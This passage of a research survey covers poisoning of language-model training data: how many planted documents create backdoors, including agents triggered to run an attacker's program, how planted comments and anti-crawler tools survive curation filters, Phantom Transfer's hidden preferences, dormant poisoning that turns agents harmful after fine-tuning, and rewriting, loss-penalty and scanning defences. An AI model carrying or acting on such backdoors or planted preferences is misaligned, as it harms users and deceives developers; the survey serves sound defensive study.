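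The result makes filtering harder. A filter can look for text laid out as a chat, but documents in the second style have no common layout. They must all mention the attacker's command, however, and an attacker who used the same address in every document would leave a repeated string in the data.

### How the two studies compare

The two figures, 250 documents and 0.1% of the data, seem far apart partly because of their units. The documents in the second study were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each.

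| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish | A command that runs the attacker's program |
| Largest model and its data | 13B, 260 billion tokens | 4B, 100 billion tokens |
| Lowest amount with an effect in the largest model | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens (0.00016%) | 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens (0.0005%) |
| Strength of the effect at that amount | Perplexity up by more than 200 | Success on 1.4% of requests in 32 attempts |
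| Clean post-training before the test | No | Yes |

The lowest effective amounts are almost the same in tokens, but their effects differ. The 1.4% in the second study comes from one training run with the rare string, and the single-attempt rate was 0.07%. The command never appeared on the same requests without the trigger, so there was some trace of a backdoor, but an attacker could not rely on it. Reaching 92.7% took about 500,000 documents and 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many tokens as it took to produce gibberish.

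Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five runs across the three model sizes, and the finished agents never produced the command. This does not refute the earlier result, because the test differed in several ways. At 200 tokens each, 250 documents contain about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as many as in the earlier study, and the behaviour was more complicated and had to survive post-training. Neither study varied document length separately, so it is unclear whether the amount of poison is better measured in documents or tokens. Anthropic points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the data could make that page longer.

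The second study also doesn't settle whether the absolute number or the percentage matters for agents. With the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate over 32 attempts was 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.8% for the 4B model, each in a single run on a different amount of data. The attack on the 4B model succeeded slightly less often with 50,000 documents than with 2,500. These erratic differences look more like chance than evidence for either rule. For the more dangerous ordinary-text trigger, the researchers tested nothing between 0.003% and 0.1%, so nobody knows how quickly the 92.7% success rate falls as the poisoned share of the data shrinks.

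The experiments rule out a fixed percentage of poisoned data as a general threshold for backdoors. For simple behaviours, they support a fixed number of documents instead, with good evidence from pretraining models of up to 13B parameters and from fine-tuning. Getting a finished agent to take harmful actions probably requires many more than 250 documents, and the number may depend on the trigger, the model and the wording of the documents. Several researchers worked on more than one of these pretraining studies, so independent replication would be valuable.

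### Frontier models and filtered data

All the pretraining experiments here were far smaller than a frontier model's training run. The largest used 260 billion tokens, while the estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite for a 520B model is 11 trillion, about 42 times as many. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, 250 documents like those of Souly and colleagues would be less than 0.000004% of such a dataset. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they are extrapolating from three small models. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model trains on more high-quality text. Neither study tested whether a backdoor would survive this stage.

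Both teams also assumed that their documents reach the training set. Hu and colleagues added the poison to a web corpus that its makers had already filtered, so the documents never passed through those filters. A quality filter can easily catch long runs of random tokens, which makes the gibberish documents less realistic than the prose. The number of pages an attacker has to publish depends on how likely each one is to get through a real curation pipeline. If a pipeline removed 99% of the poisoned pages, an attacker who needed 250 in the final dataset would have to get 25,000 crawled.

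## How much planted text survives into training data

Two 2026 studies measured how much text planted on web pages survives crawling and a curation pipeline. One tracked comments on ordinary web pages, and the other tracked the output of tools that site owners use against AI crawlers.

### The stages of a curation pipeline

Many pipelines start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to Graf and colleagues, it supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training set, and all the documents in two others, FineWeb and DCLM.

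Common Crawl stores the HTML of each page, the code that a site's server sends to a browser. Text extraction converts this to plain text and is meant to leave out menus and other clutter. Hand-written rules, called heuristics, then remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language filter removes pages in unwanted languages. Dolma 3, for example, keeps only pages that a small classifier labels as English with more than 65% confidence. A quality classifier, trained on examples to recognize good text, scores the remaining pages, and the pipeline removes those below a threshold. Duplicate removal deletes pages that are nearly the same as others. Pipelines differ in the order of these stages, and some have no quality classifier. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite the surviving pages in better prose.

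These filters mostly evaluate whole pages. Suppose a visitor leaves a comment under an article on repotting houseplants, claiming that ferns thrive on salt water. If the article is long and well written, the page will probably pass, comment included, because no stage checks the claim about salt water. If the article is in Finnish, an English-only pipeline will discard both the article and the comment.

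### Comments on ordinary web pages

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, because that could have harmed the people who use them. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for comment sections. They then replaced existing comments in the stored copies with their own text, short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the extraction and filters of Dolma 3. The chance that a planted comment reaches the training set is a product of three probabilities:

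chance of inclusion = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

The table applies these rates to a million crawled pages and splits the filters into their stages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Heuristics | 28.8% | 7,000 |
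| English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Duplicate removal made no difference. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, so most of the losses had little to do with the poison. The researchers also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. That makes sense if the filters respond mainly to the page around the comment.

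If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to plant 250 documents, the number used in earlier backdoor experiments (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million attempts and consider this feasible with automated posting. Most of these attempts would fall on pages with no comment section, so an attacker who skipped those pages would have to post only about 6,300 comments (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)).

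In other respects, the estimate rests on assumptions that favor the attacker. It counts every page with comments as open, although only about 23% of such pages in the paper's breakdown accepted comments without an account. It leaves out spam filters and moderators, which cannot be detected from a stored copy of a page. It also assumes that the next crawl will revisit the page.

The figure of 250 documents doesn't apply directly to comments either, because those documents were much longer. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain about a thirtieth as much text. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about thirty times as many comments.

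Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. This comparison shows how large the exposed surface is, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that figure.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Graf and colleagues found that automated advertising, which anyone can buy, does not work as a way to plant text in Common Crawl's copies of other people's pages. Over a million advertising slots on these stored pages contained no text advertisements, and 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. A script fills the slots when a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl does not run scripts.

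They then opened 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does run them. About three quarters of the slots now held a frame from the advertising network, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the rest of the page. Some slots contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser; it was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray program code. The test did not cover sponsored articles or other advertisements that a site's owner places by hand.

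Rewriting removes some kinds of poison and leaves others. The researchers planted four kinds in pages that had passed every filter, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents, and text that repeated an earlier passage word for word survived in 1.0%. The content of harmful dialogues survived in 70%, but their trigger survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%.

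Paraphrasing disables a backdoor that depends on an odd string of characters, because the rewriting model treats the string as noise. It does much less against a false statement in ordinary prose. The company name that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger might well survive too, since a good paraphrase keeps names, but nobody has tested this.

### A brand preference that fades

To test how surviving comments could affect models, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3's web text with planted questions and answers that favoured one brand over a rival. They used three pairs of brands, including Citroën and Renault. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of safe and helpful answers. To measure the preference, they showed each model two answers that were identical except for swapped brand names, and recorded how often it gave the higher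 probability to the answer favouring the attacker's brand. They kept the test questions out of the training data.

The table shows the rise over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, when 0.1% of the training tokens were poison.

| Model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65M | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +20.7 | +0.9 |
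| 1.3B | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Pretraining shifted models of every size by about the same amount. Fine-tuning then removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. The remaining shift in the largest model may be partly noise, since a tenth as much poison left a slightly bigger shift in that model (3.3 points).

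The backdoors of Hu and colleagues, by contrast, were stronger in larger models even after post-training, possibly because a brand preference has no trigger. It affects probabilities whenever the brands come up, so any general change in how the model answers can disturb it, whereas clean fine-tuning rarely affects a rule about a rare situation. Document style doesn't explain the difference, since plain prose worked best for Hu and colleagues, but in Graf and colleagues' tests, comments without question-and-answer labels left no preference in the fine-tuned 1.3B model.

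Size alone cannot be the explanation either, because the two studies also differ in the planted behaviour, the post-training and the measure of success. Earlier, in 2024, Zhang, Rando and colleagues reported that a planted preference for a product did survive post-training at the same poison rate.

The lowest poison rate Graf and colleagues trained on was 0.001% of tokens. For the 1.3B model, which read about 52 billion tokens, that is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length they tested. An attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many through the pipeline, and the result after fine-tuning was a shift of 2.3 points. Comments look like a more promising way to plant a narrow backdoor than to promote a brand, but the researchers did not train a model on a backdoor delivered this way.

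### Tools that site owners use against crawlers

Some people already publish corrupted text in the hope that AI developers will collect it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, followed the output of three such tools from the websites that serve it to the training data. (The lead author is not the Zhang of the 2024 study, and most of the team works at CISPA, a German research centre for information security.)

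Poison Fountain is a web service that appeared around the start of 2026. Website owners forward crawler requests to it, and it answers each one with newly generated text or code that reads normally but contains errors. In one example, a baseball report names a team that does not exist. In another, a program has two branches swapped, so it discards a value it should save. The project's website, as quoted by Futurism, describes machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and states the aim "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

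Nepenthes, released in January 2025, is a crawler trap that generates an endless series of pages whose links lead only to more such pages. According to the developer's description, which OSnews reproduces, it responds slowly on purpose to waste the crawler's time, and the site owner can choose to fill the pages with babble. A Markov generator produces the babble by picking each word according to which words followed the previous ones in some sample text, so neighbouring words fit together but the text as a whole is meaningless.

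The third tool, Iocaine, builds a similar maze out of titles and links with hardly any text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues sent a crawler through their own copy. On an ordinary site of matching design, the crawler ran out of pages after 395 requests. In the maze, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests.

### What the public pipelines let through

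The team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Three team members read a random sample of 322, looking for false facts, broken logic, and invented or misused programming functions. They found at least one of these defects in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents.

The code then went through the filtering pipeline of StarCoder2, an open code model, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of 2,000 unfiltered files from GitHub. Filtering hardly changed the share of faulty code, which was 65.2% among the audited documents that passed. The audit covered only Poison Fountain's output, so it gives no defect rate for ordinary code, which also has plenty of bugs. StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, not from crawled web pages, so the result shows what would happen if somebody uploaded the code to a repository, which another tool already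 does automatically.

Text fared very differently from one pipeline to the next. C4, in the table below, is an older web corpus.

| Source of the text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
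| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

The 0.1% for DCLM overstates its defence against poisoned text, because DCLM removed almost as large a share of genuine technical documentation (next row), the genre that most of Poison Fountain's text imitates. FineWeb removed a larger share of the genuine text than of the imitation. A single heuristic, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97% of the removals of Poison Fountain's text. The filters removed it because it looked like a manual, not because of its errors.

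The quality classifiers did no better at filtering out planted text. On its own, DCLM's classifier would have kept 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

The low figures for the traps are also limited reassurance, because formatting can greatly change how many pages pass the filters. A blogger had built a trap with a different page layout, and 69.1% of its pages passed FineWeb's filters. When the researchers rebuilt that layout and filled it with their own babble, one formatting change raised the pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%, although the words were equally meaningless in both versions.

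The team also ran documents from three attacks published by researchers through the same pipelines. The poisoned documents passed about as often as their clean originals, with pass rates never differing by more than 6.4 percentage points.

### From the web archive to a released dataset

Planted text can reach training data only if a crawler copies it. Commercial AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for eight sites that Reddit users had named as serving planted text. In the six crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 distinct documents from three of the sites: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers run all three sites. The archive had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain site on the list.

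The researchers also looked for trap pages in FineWeb. They searched two crawls from 2025, containing more than 443 million FineWeb documents in total, and found one page from Nepenthes. Common Crawl had stored 36 Nepenthes pages in those crawls. FineWeb's filters passed about 3% of such pages when measured, so we would expect about one to remain.

These quantities are tiny, and they are a poor measure of harm because the team trained no model on the pipelines' output. The team tested four public pipelines but no large AI company's private system, and developers with more resources may filter better.

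Poison Fountain also may not work the way its supporters hope. Red Hot Cyber reports that the idea rests largely on the study that planted a backdoor with 250 documents. In that study, every poisoned document taught the same rule. Poison Fountain instead generates new errors for every request, and each defect that the auditors confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. Such unrelated errors would at most lower a model's general quality, without creating a backdoor. Halder and colleagues found that the share of poisoned data matters for that kind of damage. Fourteen archived documents make up a negligible share of a model's training data.

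### Nightshade

Nightshade, a tool released in January 2024, poisons pictures by changing them slightly, so that a person still sees a cat but a model in training picks up features of a dog. If a developer trains an image generator on enough of these pictures, requests for a cat produce something like a dog. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, told Communications of the ACM that the aim is to make training on unlicensed work too risky. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that fewer than 100 altered images can corrupt the response to one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, and that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days.

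They also cite later studies which found that such protections become less effective when developers adapt their training or apply simple processing, such as enlarging the images. Artists are at a disadvantage because a published picture stays the same, while developers can try new countermeasures on it for years.

### The dispute over poisoning as protest

Supporters of these tools base their case on consent. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may copy which pages, but nothing forces a crawler to comply. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that crawlers obey only some of these requests. 404 Media reports that owners also struggle to name the crawlers they want to refuse, because companies use several and often rename them. Some companies promise not to train on pages they fetch for their search engines, but *Somesite I Used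 To Crawl* (2024) points out that site owners can't enforce or verify that promise.

The most concrete complaint about AI crawlers is server load. The owner of a small site pays for the crawlers' traffic and gets nothing in return. The developer of the Nepenthes tarpit began work on it after Facebook's crawler had made over 30 million requests to his site, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*.

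Unpaid use of their work gives artists and writers another reason to poison data. Thomson argues that poisoning can be a fair response to an intrusion on artists' moral rights. Three Monash University academics, in an essay republished by Stuff (2026), compare it to the sabotage that workers have long used in labour disputes. They argue that it may count as justified civil disobedience if AI companies cause serious injustice with the state's approval, but concede that it may break computer misuse laws in the United States and Britain.

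MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a proposal by Northwestern University researchers for the public to bargain with technology companies by withholding data or contributing bad data. Such a threat works only if the company notices the damage, and there is no evidence yet that one has.

Opponents object mainly that the damage falls on other people. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results included the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, traces the error partly to a Reddit group that invents stories for AI systems to repeat, including one about the vice president's death from rabies, and partly to the AI muddling its sources. The false text took effect through search, so no curation pipeline could filter it out. It misled ordinary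 users who had no say in how anyone trains a model. The Monash academics acknowledge this problem, since people tend to trust AI answers even when the quality falls.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* predicts more serious harm in specialised models for hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. This is plausible, but the article cites no case. The evidence is better for models built on public data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found the poison in Common Crawl and FineWeb, which are free to developers who can't afford their own crawl. Graf and colleagues add that open projects publish their filters, which attackers can study, and that poison can more easily saturate a language with little text online. A protest against the largest companies may therefore do more damage to a university's model, or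 one for a small language, than to those companies' models.

In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that AI systems are easy to fool but doubts that poisoning them counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made content.

The consent argument is strongest for tools that spare crawlers that obey robots.txt. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for internet forums, hides links to poisoned pages but by default disallows those pages in robots.txt, so a crawler that fetches them has ignored a clear refusal. The sites that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined had no such warning. Nepenthes left its maze open to all crawlers by default, and Poison Fountain's own server returned generated content even when a crawler requested robots.txt.

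Site owners who mainly want relief from crawler traffic don't need to publish falsehoods. Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, offers all its customers a maze of decoy pages for crawlers that ignore their rules, as described in its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025). Schneier writes in *AI Data Poisoning* that Cloudflare bases the pages on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. The decoy pages still waste the crawler's time, and if they end up in a training set, their content should at least be true.

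### What filters would have to check

Existing filters test whether a page looks like good text, so an attacker who writes well can get past them. Checking correctness is much harder to automate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human auditors. The auditors agreed with one another at 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the best model agreed with them at only 0.57. Some models reported about the right share of faulty documents but flagged the wrong ones, and all of them missed some of the broken logic and misused functions that the auditors had found. Looking up whether a function exists doesn't help much. Among Python programs that used the language's standard library, 3.4% of those from Poison Fountain and 3.8% of real ones referred to something the library doesn't contain. A developer could run the programs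 and test what they do, but that costs far more than using a filter that only reads them.

Checking the source takes less work and doesn't depend on how convincing the text is. Reddit posts had named all three sites with output in Common Crawl, so a developer who followed such posts could have blocked them. But that blocklist would have missed two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which none of the posts had mentioned. The researchers found another 4,353 documents of tool output there, nearly eight times as many as on the three known sites together. A blocklist would also miss an owner who quietly serves Poison Fountain's text from an otherwise respectable domain.

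Graf and colleagues propose separating visitors' comments from the site's own text during extraction, then either dropping the comments or filtering them on their own. A pipeline could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings there, such as requiring accounts and limiting how fast one visitor can post, would block automated posting on many pages. Dropping all comments would be simplest, but on forums and question-and-answer sites the visitors' posts are the content, and keeping them would require judging each post separately.

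## Removing poison from data and from trained models

A developer who suspects that poisoned data has got through a pipeline's filters can examine the data more closely or rewrite it before training, and can audit or retrain the model afterwards.

### Poison that no single example shows

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on fine-tuning data that still works when the defender knows exactly how the attacker made the data. The attacker takes the prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 examples, and has a teacher model write new answers. The teacher is told to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom, and to be brief. The attacker then deletes every answer that might reveal the target, using about 100 search patterns and a language model that rates each answer three times for any hint of favour.

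The remaining answers look like training material for a concise assistant. One, for example, converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Yet a second model, the student, comes to favour the target after being fine-tuned on them. The team asked each student to name its favourite in 50 differently worded questions and counted how often it named the target. Students almost never named the target if they were trained on answers from a teacher that had not been told to love it.

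Phantom Transfer builds on subliminal learning. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could acquire a preference for owls by training on strings of numbers written by another model, but the effect nearly vanished when the two models came from different families. Phantom Transfer works across families, and text from Google's Gemma-3 changed the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The strength of the attack is hard to predict. When the target was Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him in 96% of answers and Gemma-4-12B in only 6%.

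An invented example shows why checking answers one at a time can fail. Suppose half of a normal teacher's answers end with a full stop, compared with 52% of a poisoned teacher's. A full stop is almost no evidence that a particular answer is poisoned, and a filter that removed every answer ending with one would discard half of a clean dataset. In 50,000 answers, however, the poisoned teacher produces about 1,000 extra full stops, nearly nine times the standard deviation expected by chance (√(50,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 112). Training adds up small influences from all the examples, so a student can learn a pattern that can't be detected in any one of them. A defender could find this pattern by counting full stops across the whole dataset, but would first need to know that full stops were the feature to count.

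Nobody yet knows which features carry the preference in the real attack. Draganov and colleagues suspect subtle associations of wording that most models learn in pretraining. Their tests support this: students trained on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended prompts, which leave the teacher more choice of words, produced the target in over 50% of tests, compared with under 20% for the same number of answers to moderately open-ended prompts. The team also pushed the teacher towards the target by altering its internal activations, and filtered nothing out. The resulting text praised the target openly but usually had less effect on students, which is harder to explain.

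### What filtering and paraphrasing achieved

The team tested ten defences, plus a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. One filter looked for unusual word frequencies, and another used a language model as a judge. Each had a basic and an informed version. The team told the informed judge what the target, method and teacher were, and gave the informed word filter a clean version of the same dataset for comparison.

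Both basic filters caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset, where an odd word marked each one. Against Phantom Transfer, no filter in either version caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The informed judge found some traces, such as a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", a British term. The basic judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset but at most 1.2% of any poisoned one.

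The table shows how often students named the target after three of the treatments. Gemma-3 was the teacher, and GPT-5.1-mini did the paraphrasing.

| Student and target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
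| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That is fair for the judge, which lowered the average from 58% to 51%. But paraphrasing lowered it by more than a third, to 36%, though it failed completely in the last row. With about 50 questions per figure, a ten-point difference in a single row may be due to chance.

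Four of the other defences looked for outliers in a numerical representation of each example, and the attack still succeeded in 30% to 82% of tests on GPT-4.1 mini. The last was a classifier trained on real poisoned examples for the same targets, which no ordinary defender would have. It chose the correct category out of five only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Even so, filtering with it reduced the Stalin attack's success rate to 0%, while the rates for the other three attacks stayed between 34% and 56%.

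The attack has a serious practical limit, because in the main experiments the attacker supplied every answer in the dataset. Its success also depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. So a few hundred planted web pages, which can be enough for a simple backdoor, would probably achieve nothing here. The developers most at risk are those who fine-tune on a set of answers from somebody else's model. If they distrust the supplier, they can discard the whole set without identifying the bad examples.

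### Rewriting examples before training

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every training example, suspicious or not. In the attacks they studied, a model learns to link a trigger phrase with a harmful answer because the two keep appearing together.

Rewriting can break the link between the trigger and the harmful part of an example. The trigger usually adds nothing to the meaning of a prompt, so the rewriter tends to drop or reword it. The rewriter is also instructed to remove harmful intent, which makes the harmful part harmless. If either part disappears or varies between examples, the model has no consistent link to learn.

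Halloran and Bhatt's main addition is to show the rewriter three harmless texts as models for each rewrite. The software picks the texts closest in meaning to the example from a trusted collection. The authors justify this with Bayes' theorem:

odds of a harmless rewrite with the texts = odds without them × (probability of the texts if the rewriter is in a harmless mode ÷ their probability if it is in a harmful mode)

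If the odds of a harmless rewrite are 3 to 1 without the texts and the ratio is 2, the odds become 6 to 1, so the chance of a harmless rewrite rises from 75% to 86%. The paper presents the improvement as guaranteed, but its proof assumes the ratio is above 1. The proof also doesn't show how large the improvement is, or whether harmless-looking text can still carry poison.

The experiments covered five backdoor attacks on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each dataset had 800 examples, half of them poisoned. An attack counted as successful if the model did not refuse a harmful request that contained the trigger. The times in the table are for one attack on the 8B model.

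| Defence | Average attack success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless texts as models | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting with the same instructions alone | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% | 6.4 minutes |
| CROW, which changes how the model trains | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen, which checks answers as the model writes them | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

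Rewriting the 800 examples took 1.13 minutes. At that speed, rewriting a dataset the size of Alpaca would take about 73 minutes on the same graphics card, which is practical for fine-tuning. Rewriting pretraining data would take far more computing time.

When the four models were fine-tuned on a rewritten version of a clean instruction dataset, their average scores on seven standard benchmarks stayed the same or rose by up to 2.4%. These benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and reasoning, so they would not show whether a rewritten specialised dataset still taught its speciality. In the backdoor tests, the rewriter was also told to be terse and limited to 256 tokens, which could damage long answers.

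Rewriting with harmless texts also helped against poison without a trigger. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, the undefended models complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests. Rewriting with harmless texts cut the rate to between 26% and 35%, while plain paraphrasing left it at 58% to 73%.

The two papers test different attacks and do not contradict each other. Halloran and Bhatt tested five backdoors, all of which used fixed phrases and visibly harmful answers, and none of which was designed to survive rewriting. The answers in a Phantom Transfer dataset are already harmless, so a rewriter told to remove harm would find nothing to remove. Plain paraphrasing, the only defence tested in both papers, gave similar results. It cut the success rate by 45% in relative terms in Halloran and Bhatt's tests and by 39% in the Phantom Transfer table above, though the two measures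 differ too much for a close comparison. Paraphrasing was also only partly effective in Graf and colleagues' test on planted comments, where it removed odd strings but kept most brand claims.

Phantom Transfer also suggests that rewriting data adds a risk, because a rewriter that someone had tampered with could introduce a hidden preference into clean data. The rewriter writes every example in the final dataset, just as the teacher does in the attack.

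### Models that turn harmful after fine-tuning

An attacker can also publish a finished model. With dormant poisoning, which Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) introduced for text models, the released model passes safety tests but becomes harmful when a user fine-tunes it on harmless data. The attacker simulates this fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model so that it behaves badly only after being fine-tuned.

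Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, extended the attack to agents, including ones that act on screenshots. They gave a single agent three harmful behaviours, including aiding fraud and spreading disinformation. After only 100 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary tool-use examples, the rate of harmful actions in an agent based on Qwen3-4B rose from 1.0% to 98.7%, and from 27% to 89% on a benchmark that the attacker had not trained for.

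Their defence uses the released model's own behaviour as a reference, which is possible because the attacker has to make that model look safe. Before fine-tuning, the user collects 50 harmful requests and records how the model responds to each. The model also writes a harmless version of each request. For example, it replaces a request to install software from an untrusted link with one to open the official download page.

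During fine-tuning, the software previews each update before applying it. It checks how the update would change the loss on the recorded responses, a number that is low when the model finds a response likely. It then adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = task loss + μ × average of [max(0, h) + max(0, b)]

Here h is the predicted rise in loss, compared with the released model, when the recorded response follows the harmful request. A positive h means the safe response is becoming less likely. The term b is the predicted fall in loss when the same response follows the harmless version of the request, which would mean the model is starting to refuse ordinary requests. The setting μ controls the strength of the penalty. If the loss on a recorded refusal was 0.5 at release and an update would raise it to 0.8, then h is 0.3. If the update would lower the loss to 0.4, there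 is no penalty.

The table shows rates of harmful responses or actions. For agents, each figure is an average over two benchmarks.

| Model | At release | After ordinary fine-tuning | After defended fine-tuning | Task score, ordinary / defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, text | 3.0% | 92.5% | 1.0% | 61.6 / 62.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, text | 0.0% | 61.5% | 1.0% | 72.5 / 74.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, text | 0.0% | 82.5% | 2.0% | 68.9 / 68.8 |
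| Qwen3-4B, language agent | 14.0% | 93.9% | 3.5% | 85.9 / 85.5 |
| Granite-4.2-8B, language agent | 13.2% | 90.2% | 13.0% | 73.5 / 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, multimodal agent | 23.3% | 80.3% | 14.2% | 70.0 / 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, multimodal agent | 8.3% | 64.5% | 0.0% | 67.7 / 67.9 |

Mixing the 50 safe responses into the fine-tuning data also suppressed the harmful text, but the resulting models refused 20% to 56% of harmless test prompts, compared with at most 7.6% for models trained with the preview. The defence took 3.16 seconds per training step, compared with 2.71 to 2.98 for four alternatives.

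To apply the defence, the user needs the model's weights (its parameters), control over every training step and a set of harmful requests that covers the kind of harm they fear. The defence does not require a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of how the attacker poisoned it. Customers who fine-tune a model through a company's online service could not apply it themselves.

The multimodal tests used the weakest reference material. In one of them, a separate model judged only 78% of the recorded actions safe. When the researchers replaced half of the examples with harmful ones, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6.4% to 49.1% on one benchmark. They did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it and planned around it.

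### Looking for an unknown backdoor

Clean post-training often leaves a backdoor in place, so a developer may want to check a model for one before using it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so they often reproduce parts of them, including the trigger, when given only the special markers from their chat format. The scanner tries pieces of this text as triggers and ranks them by how strongly they draw the model's attention and make its output predictable. Partial triggers often work too, which makes the search easier.

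According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to find.

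In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model. Three methods that gradually adjusted a prompt to provoke the behaviour never recovered a trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are general-purpose prompts that get past a model's safety training.

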